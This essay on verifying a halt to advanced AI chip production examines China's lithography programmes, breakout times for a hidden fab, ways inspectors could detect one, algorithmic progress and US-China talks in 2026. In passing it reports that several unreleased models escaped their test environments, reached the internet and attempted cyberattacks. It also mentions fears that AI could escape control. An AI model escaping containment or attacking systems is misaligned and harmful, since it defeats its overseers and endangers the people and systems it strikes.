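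The project got its skills and many of its parts from abroad. Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born ASML engineers who had recently retired, and China offered returning specialists signing bonuses of up to $700,000. The AI Futures Project notes that people involved said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the ASML veterans. Buyers obtained old ASML, Nikon and Canon equipment at auctions and through intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and rebuilt them while cameras recorded every desk.

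The secrecy seems to have worked quite well. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already complete, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may have meant a machine ready for chip production, in which case he could still be right. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. Its builders had failed to copy ASML's compact design and made a much larger machine, with optics less precise than Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

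By the autumn of 2026 China still had no EUV machine in production. IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists on 29 September that China was developing the machines but relied on DUV for now. Huawei was trying to make up for this partly by designing chips with shorter wiring between transistors.

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that it was three to five years from mass production. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. All else being equal, a wafer would take 40 times as long to expose with Langdao Silex's source. A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts.

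Public announcements like this are a poor guide to what China can do. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Another Korean professor points out that state-funded projects have to show results. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), which interviewed both, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. But a government also has reason to keep its best work quiet, as China did in Shenzhen.

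### The DUV machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV, in which a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer helps print finer patterns. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making these machines. The next day, Potkin (2026) identified it for Reuters as Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders had set up the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it had absorbed teams from SMEE, China's older lithography firm, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Aishengna had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations.

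The table compares Chinese lithography with ASML's.

| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines, 2026 | About 5 planned | About 130 |
| Immersion DUV machines, 2027 | About 20 planned | About 170, if it expands as planned |
| Wafers an hour, immersion DUV | Not disclosed | 330 |
| EUV light source | 15 to 100 watts, in prototypes | About 600 watts |
| EUV machines making chips | None known | Hundreds shipped |

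China's planned output for 2026 is less than 4 percent of ASML's, and the first machines are going to chipmakers for testing. JP Morgan analysts said in Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) that producing a handful of machines is different from producing ones that can run reliably over thousands of wafers.

The machines aren't fully Chinese either. Some critical parts come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited this year's output. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, 2026). In November SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers made more than 90 percent of the key components in its own chip-printing machines, which it said were moving into volume production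 (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). But in August the most advanced machine SMEE sold was still a 90-nanometre model, far from what AI chips need.

Weeks before the July news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion machines able to make 7-nanometre chips would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. Five machines on trial don't meet that standard, although ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the forecast as overtaken by events.

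The forecasters started from ASML's history and judged that the best Chinese prototype of 2025 was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to produce a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC began making such chips commercially three years later. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV, and a second method, based on when each country's industry began the work, gives 2038 to 2044. The forecasters also knew of a Chinese plan to start mass-producing immersion machines as early as 2027, so production began perhaps a year ahead of that plan rather than a decade ahead of the forecast.

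Other analysts expect faster progress on DUV. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS thinks China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV tools within ten. ASML's history is only one case, and Chinese engineers know which of its approaches worked and which failed. They can also use AI, which ASML couldn't in the 2010s, for tasks such as writing the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. The AI Futures Project calls this a large source of uncertainty. AI could plausibly bring these dates forward by several years, though engineers would still have to build and test the hardware.

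### Keeping a project secret and making chips in volume

China has shown that a government can keep a lithography project out of public view for years. Almost three years passed between Aishengna's founding and Reuters naming it, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The Shenzhen laboratory employed people from a close-knit industry, yet the news didn't get out until the machine was finished.

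Neither project has had to make chips in volume, which is much harder to do in secret. Lithography engineers improve their machines by running them in a working fab with the chipmaker's staff, finding faults and trying again. A TSMC director described TSMC and ASML as "one team". ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use its EUV machines in commercial production until 2019. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going.

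SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine since September 2025. It can do this because it runs a large, legal business with real wafers and foreign equipment for all the other steps. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, mostly in the open. If a halt closed China's leading fabs, a secret lithography project would lose its test site and would also have to hide all its other purchases.

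But a state could use machines it already has instead of building new ones. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 alone, and SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on machines from ASML. If China left a few of these machines out of its equipment declaration, it could start a secret plant without solving the problems in Shenzhen. This would be easier still for countries that already have EUV machines and people who can run them, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Chinese negotiators would have at least as much reason to worry about a hidden American fab as American negotiators would have to worry about a Chinese one.

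### How long would a breakout take?

Breakout time for chips would run from the decision to cheat until the state had enough of them to matter. A simple estimate is:

time = restart or construction + production cycle + chips needed ÷ chips per month

chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A small production line could process 1,000 wafers a month, about a hundredth of a very large fab's capacity. If each wafer has room for 60 large dies, half of them work, and each finished chip uses two working dies, the line would make 1,000 × 60 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 15,000 chips a month.

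In the next table, the yield varies and the state wants 100,000 chips. The production cycle, from blank wafer to finished chip, takes five months. An existing line takes three months to restart, and a new secret plant takes four years to build.

| Yield | Chips per month | Months to make 100,000 | Total from an existing line | Total from a new plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 33 | 41 months | 86 months |
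| 20% | 6,000 | 17 | 25 months | 70 months |
| 50% | 15,000 | 7 | 15 months | 60 months |
| 80% | 24,000 | 4 | 12 months | 57 months |

If the production line already exists, the total time ranges from one year to more than three, depending on yield. If the state has to build the plant, construction takes most of the time whatever the yield. The four-year estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that someone will supply the machines. A state that first had to develop its own EUV machines might need another ten years.

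An open breakout would be much faster. If a government expelled the inspectors and restarted a whole fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, it could have 100,000 chips in about eight months. Nearly all of that time would go to restarting the fab and running the first wafers through production. Once the first chips were finished, the fab could make 100,000 in about two days at a 50 percent yield. But other governments would know from the first day and would have those eight months to respond.

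Some inputs to an estimate of chip output are much more certain than others. Anyone who knows a chip's design can work out how many dies fit on a wafer and how many go into each chip. If inspectors knew the number of machines, they could roughly estimate wafers per month, but they would have to guess the yield. SMIC apparently hasn't reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres, even with experienced staff and an open supply chain.

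Yield is a particular problem with DUV because each extra step it requires is another chance to misalign a layer or add a defect, as an analyst explains in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). If a process had 30 extra steps and each ruined 1 percent of the dies, only 74 percent would survive those steps (0.99^30).

The number of chips needed is the least certain input. If a state needed 8,000 chips, as in the earlier example, instead of 100,000, an existing line would take about eight and a half months at a 50 percent yield and less than eleven at 10 percent, so low yield would do little to delay production. If 80 chips were enough, the line would need to process only six wafers at the 50 percent yield.

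The estimate also covers only processors. A state without a supply of HBM would have to hide a memory plant as well or accept slower designs. Building the memory plant could easily take longer than making the processors.

### What would give a hidden fab away?

A plant making 1,000 wafers a month would be far smaller than the fabs people usually have in mind when they say fabs can't be hidden. Its electricity use would be even less of a clue than a full-sized fab's, and its clean room could sit inside an ordinary-looking factory, where satellites would probably miss it.

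Fabs also release fluorinated gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 emissions using air measurements, and in principle they could look for these gases the same way. But aluminium smelters emit some of the same gases, a careful operator can destroy most of the gas before it escapes, and older fabs that stayed open would emit far more than one small secret plant.

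The chips would be harder to hide than the plant if the state used them in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The line in the example would make enough chips to fill a site of that size in about three weeks. Satellites might miss the chips if the state spread them over many smaller sites, though this would make computing with them somewhat less efficient.

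Tracking people and purchases seems more promising, as it did with most past weapons programmes. Reuters learned about the Shenzhen laboratory from people who knew the project. Its journalists also found auction listings for old ASML equipment, which showed where parts might be coming from. Corporate and recruitment records showed that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng shared an address. If a few reporters could find this much, a well-funded inspectorate with legal access to employment and company records should do better. But the Reuters sources were discussing a project that broke no treaty. People in a secret fab would risk much more by talking, and a government could hire fewer people who might talk. Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production.

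Inspectors could also trace payments, although Wasil and colleagues warn that bank secrecy laws and poor international cooperation limit this. Intermediary companies, like those that bought parts for the Shenzhen machine, would make payments even harder to trace.

### Should inspectors track machines or search for buildings?

If inspectors tracked lithography machines instead of searching for buildings, they could work from a list, as they did with Iran's centrifuge rotors. Very few firms make these machines, and each complete one has a serial number and a first owner. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument for following AI chips through the supply chain instead of hunting for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking chipmaking equipment as well, which would strengthen controls on fabs as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

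*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes several ways to cheat. A state could under-report what its declared machines produce, put undeclared machines in a declared fab, build an undeclared fab, or divert machines on their way to destruction. Tracking the machines would help against all of these except under-reporting, which inspectors would have to detect by counting wafers.

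But the count would have to be very accurate. If each wafer needs 50 exposures, a line making 1,000 wafers a month needs 50,000, which ASML's fastest immersion machine could complete in about a week. Even at a tenth of that speed, two or three machines would be enough. China has several hundred DUV machines, so a count that missed 1 percent of them could leave enough for a small secret fab. The fab would also need machines for etching, coating and measuring, but Chinese firms make more of those themselves, so foreign sales records would be less useful for counting them.

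Spare parts are harder to track than whole machines. Chinese fabs already keep older ASML machines running with independent engineers and grey-market parts. If the Zeiss lenses in the Chinese immersion machine came through a middleman or out of an older machine, Zeiss's sales records wouldn't show where they ended up. Inspectors would have to record every transfer of used machines and major parts, and watch owners destroy any they scrapped.

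Materials might be easier to control. Fabs print patterns in a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, which keeps for only months, so a cheating state couldn't stockpile enough for ten years. Chinese producers supply less than 1 percent of the types that DUV machines use, and Chinese firms have barely begun work on the EUV kind. If every leading fab had closed, nobody would have a good reason to order EUV photoresist, so inspectors could investigate every order. Orders for DUV photoresist would be much weaker evidence of cheating while ordinary fabs were still buying it. Barnett and colleagues would also restrict silicon wafers, but ordinary fabs buy those too.

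Tracking machines still looks better than searching for buildings, mainly because inspectors would know when a machine was missing. They would then need to be able to search for it. Even together, these methods wouldn't reveal finished chips that a government had hidden before the halt.

Controls on ASML and a few other suppliers would probably rule out a secret advanced fab in most countries for many years. China is the hardest case among the countries without EUV, because it has a large stock of DUV machines and is starting to make its own. Inspectors there would need access to Aishengna, SMEE and their suppliers, as well as to foreign firms' sales records. They would also do much better to start early. If production plans hold, China will have built about 25 immersion machines by the end of 2027, few enough for inspectors to see each one, but counting them will get harder every year after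 that.

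## What would a halt gain and cost, and would governments keep to it?

Even if inspectors could rule out hidden fabs, a halt would stop only the production of new chips. Existing chips would keep running, just as the United States and Russia still had their plutonium after they closed the reactors that made it. Chips wear out much sooner than plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the chips that still work.

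### The chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

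If each of these chips were only as fast as an H100, they could train about 2,500 models a year using 10^26 operations each. A halt alone therefore wouldn't stop anybody from training a dangerous model of that size, though it would limit how much larger the biggest training runs could become. So Krueger would also buy back stray chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would move existing ones to monitored sites.

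Nobody knows how long the chips would last if owners couldn't replace them. Failure rates are a better guide than the five or six years over which cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers, since that period mostly reflects how soon they expect to want something better. Meta had roughly 200 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, according to its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At that rate, about 8 percent of the chips would fail in a year if every fault destroyed one, but some probably needed only a repair. If 10 percent of the working chips failed each year, 35 percent of the original stock would still work after ten years. Owners would also look after their chips better during a halt and take parts from broken ones.

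### How much time would a halt buy?

Developers can make more capable models by using more computation or by finding methods that need less of it. The second approach is called algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that it makes computation about six times as productive every year. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

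Suppose the stock of chips would have tripled every year without a halt. More chips and better algorithms multiply each other, so developers' effective computing power would have grown 18-fold a year, or 324-fold in two years. With a halt, it would grow only 36-fold in those two years. Developers would reach the 324-fold level after t years, where 6^t = 324:

t = ln 324 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 3.2 years

The halt would therefore delay that level by about 1.2 years. The ratio stays the same over longer periods, so ten years of progress would take about sixteen years.

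The next table varies the assumptions. In every row, developers would have reached the 324-fold level in two years without a halt.

| During the halt | Yearly gain | Years to reach 324-fold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips fail; algorithms improve sixfold a year | 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 years |
| 10% of chips fail each year | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 years |
| 25% of chips fail each year | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 years |
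| Algorithms improve only threefold a year | 3 | 5.3 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold, and 10% of chips fail | 2.7 | 5.8 | 3.8 years |
| Algorithms improve only 1.8-fold a year | 1.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 years |

Chip failures make little difference. The pace of algorithmic progress matters much more, and a halt would probably slow it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work rather than the final training of the models it released.

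How much a halt would slow research is very uncertain. Researchers would keep the chips that produced today's progress, and their companies could give them more by serving fewer customers. But each new idea might take more computing power to find than the last. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold in the first year of a halt, and that on a logarithmic scale each later year brings 80 percent of the previous year's gain. The second year brings a 4.2-fold gain and the third about 3.1-fold, and developers reach the 324-fold level after 4.7 years. Nobody has measured that percentage, and a modest change in it can turn a short delay into a permanent one. At 70 percent, developers need almost ten years. At 65 percent, they never reach that level, because all the future gains together come to only 167-fold.

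Some evidence suggests that better algorithms depend on having more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most important improvements of the past decade saved a much larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. If that continues, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain less than sixfold a year from better algorithms. China offers partial evidence against this. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' supply of chips since 2022, yet Scher and colleagues think these developers could catch up with a paused American industry in about six months. But Chinese developers also learn from foreign research and rent foreign chips, which nobody could do to the same extent if everyone had stopped.

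AI could also speed up the research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year with or without a halt, progress that would otherwise take two years would take just under three with the halt.

MIRI wants a pause that could last decades, but a halt to chip production can't provide that unless algorithmic progress also slows sharply. To spread two years of progress over twenty, governments would have to hold yearly algorithmic gains to about 1.3-fold. The need for this slowdown is probably the best argument for MIRI's separate limits on algorithm research, though inspectors would find it much harder to check those limits than to check that a fab is idle.

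### What would it cost?

The cheapest kind of halt would stop production of AI chips only. Existing AI services could continue but couldn't grow much, and the price of computing time would rise as more users competed for it. The five American technology companies that planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026 would be left with half-built data centres and no chips to put in them. They could sell some of the land and power connections, but equipment for cooling dense racks of AI chips has few other uses.

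Closing the leading fabs altogether would cost far more. TSMC's sales in 2025 were about $122 billion, and roughly three-quarters of its wafer revenue came from processes of 7 nanometres and below. Companies that build chips into other products would lose sales too. When carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, mostly cheap, older ones, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost them $210 billion in sales that year. Phone and computer makers could redesign their products around older processors, but these products would be slower and use more power.

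Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output, partly because of lost chips. A halt should cost much less, because older fabs would keep running and there would be no attacks on ports.

Taiwan would lose the most for its size, since chips make up around a third of its exports. Many Taiwanese also believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack the island, and the United States will defend it, because both need its factories. Closing the fabs would remove that protection, if it exists. It would also remove one reason for China to seize the island, though China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. A Taiwanese government would probably want a firm promise of defence in exchange, which is the term China would least want in a treaty.

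China would also object to Taiwan signing as a state, but there is a precedent for getting around this. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan isn't a member.

Replacing the fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips would cost up to $400 billion, and governments might pay half of that if they deducted for wear. Shareholders would want far more, because most of the value of chip companies comes from expected profits. At the end of 2025, investors valued Nvidia alone at more than $4 trillion. Governments rarely compensate companies for lost future profits, so much of the loss would fall on savers and pension funds. Share prices would also drop as soon as a halt looked likely, long before anyone could show that it had a benefit.

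### Is the delay worth the price?

People can accept all of these costs and still support a halt. Suppose a halt cost the world $5 trillion. If governments valued each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, the 8 billion people alive would be worth $8,000 trillion. The halt would then be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by just over 0.06 percentage points.

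That calculation leaves out the people whom AI might have saved. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a delay of 1.2 years would mean about 7 million more deaths, and the halt would have to lower the risk by roughly another 0.09 percentage points to make up for them. That brings the total to about 0.15 points, and many people who worry about AI put the risk at several percent or more. For them, the losses from a halt matter much less than whether the delay would make AI safer. It might if researchers spent the extra time learning to control powerful systems, but otherwise the same danger would arrive 1.2 years later.

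Supporters also have a good argument for acting soon. If the stock of chips triples every year, governments that wait a year will have three times as many chips to find.

The most serious objection to relying on a halt alone seems to be that it acts on the weaker cause of AI progress and makes cheating more rewarding over time. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a task that takes 8,000 chips today would take about 220 in two years and 37 in three. Most weapons bans get easier to enforce as abandoned equipment rusts and specialists retire, but a chip halt would get harder to enforce for as long as algorithmic progress outpaced the loss of chips, because every hidden chip would become more dangerous.

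Progress could be very fast when the halt ends, and some critics expect a sudden jump as developers combine years of better algorithms with a rush of new chips. But progress would start from a lower level than the world would have reached without the halt. In the example, the gain after three years is 216-fold with a halt and 5,832-fold without one. Developers would also have to wait for the fabs to restart.

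A halt to chip production looks worthwhile mainly as part of an agreement that also controls existing chips. Without those controls, a halt would probably gain a year or two, or perhaps several years if research slowed sharply.

### Why did governments accept past closures?

Past governments closed strategic industries for several reasons, and only some of them could apply to AI chips.

| Motive | Past cases | Could it apply to AI chips? |
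|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | Germany, Japan, Iraq | Only after a major war |
| Lost interest | American plutonium pits, South Africa's bombs | Not while demand is growing |
| Coercion | Taiwan in 1988, Syria in 2013 | On smaller countries, but hardly on the United States or China |
| Mutual bargain | INF missiles, plutonium reactors | Yes, if both governments are worried enough |
| Payment | CFC factories in China and India | For companies and smaller countries |

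Taiwan has already closed a strategic plant under American pressure. In January 1988 a senior scientist in its secret nuclear weapons programme defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut its largest research reactor. Taiwan gave in because it depended on American arms and protection. It still does, so the United States could probably make it close TSMC's leading fabs as well, though the economic damage would be far greater.

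Paying factories to stop making CFC-11 and related gases worked fairly well. In 1999 a fund under the Montreal Protocol agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out production. Companies could switch to other chemicals, so the money only had to cover the cost of switching. A chipmaker has nothing equivalent to switch to, and one leading fab costs more than a hundred times what China received.

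The INF Treaty is a better model for Washington and Beijing, because each side gave up missiles to get rid of the other's. Soviet leaders particularly feared the American Pershing II, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. AI could add a motive that arms control has mostly lacked. A government that expects powerful AI to escape control has reason to fear its own systems as well as its rival's, and might want to stop even if it had little trust in the other side.

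A frightening accident might create that fear. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within ten months to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the two governments didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and they built thousands in the meantime.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By September 2026 a deal on AI had begun to seem possible. Several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered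 a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw more room for cooperation on its worst risks.

The first American proposal was narrow. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

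Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They ended the meeting without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But their governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

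Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China AI talks would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep humans in charge. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

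Trump and Xi held their latest summit, the third of 2026, in Shenzhen on 19 November. It lasted about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new pledge will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

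The pledge limits how armed forces use AI, and neither leader seems to have proposed limiting how many chips anyone makes. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, but Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish version, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", he was ruling out international rules in particular, which a halt would need.

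Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He sounded more open to a deal than Trump, but on the same trip he described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged other countries to adopt more AI.

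American chip policy is still mainly about staying ahead of China. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, describes Washington's choice as trading its export controls for concessions or enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between; the fabs would keep running under either policy.

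Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting, because the trade truce between the US and China runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Could the United States push China into a deal?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a more forceful approach in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

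The most obvious exports for the United States to restrict are chips and chipmaking equipment. Bessent's comments suggest that withholding more chips might not hurt China much. The best Nvidia chip China may buy is the H200, and he said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. Equipment probably gives Washington more leverage, since China still has no EUV machine in production. But Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress without securing a lasting American lead. If he is right, the threat will weaken each year, and China could reasonably decide to wait.

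China can make threats too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and this helped bring about the trade truce. A threat to restrict trade also works best if the United States can offer to restore that trade afterwards. Under a deal that slowed AI, it could still offer to resume chip sales, but a halt would leave no new AI chips to sell, so Washington would have to offer something else.

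### Would a bargain last?

A halt would also freeze the two countries' existing stocks. By Epoch AI's figures, China has about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips, or between 5 and 6 percent, and American companies own most of the rest. Chinese companies may also own some of the chips whose owners are unidentified. If production stopped now and nothing else changed, China would be left in the position that Salib and Goldstein say it would refuse.

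To make the halt acceptable to China, the United States would have to restrict most of its own chips, perhaps by letting Chinese inspectors into the data centres that hold them. American officials who want to keep a lead would find that very hard to accept. They would also reasonably worry that Chinese researchers might secretly make a breakthrough in algorithms and do more with 1 million chips than Americans could with 15 million.

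Countries have accepted an unequal halt before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of those they had. Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could keep. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the agreement. The limits expired at the end of 1936, after almost 15 years. Japan had accepted the lower limit partly because it couldn't afford a race with the United States, and it left once its government cared more about expansion than about the cost.

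China might accept a temporary halt on similar grounds, particularly if its leaders thought they were losing the race anyway. Later leaders in either China or the United States might not keep to it. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029, before most of the proposed halts would end.

Governments would agree more readily to a halt with a fixed term, perhaps five years, than to a permanent one, but they would also know when the race was due to resume. A government that expected to restart its fabs in the fifth year would have good reason to keep its engineers together and order new machines in the fourth. Its rival would see those preparations and probably make its own.
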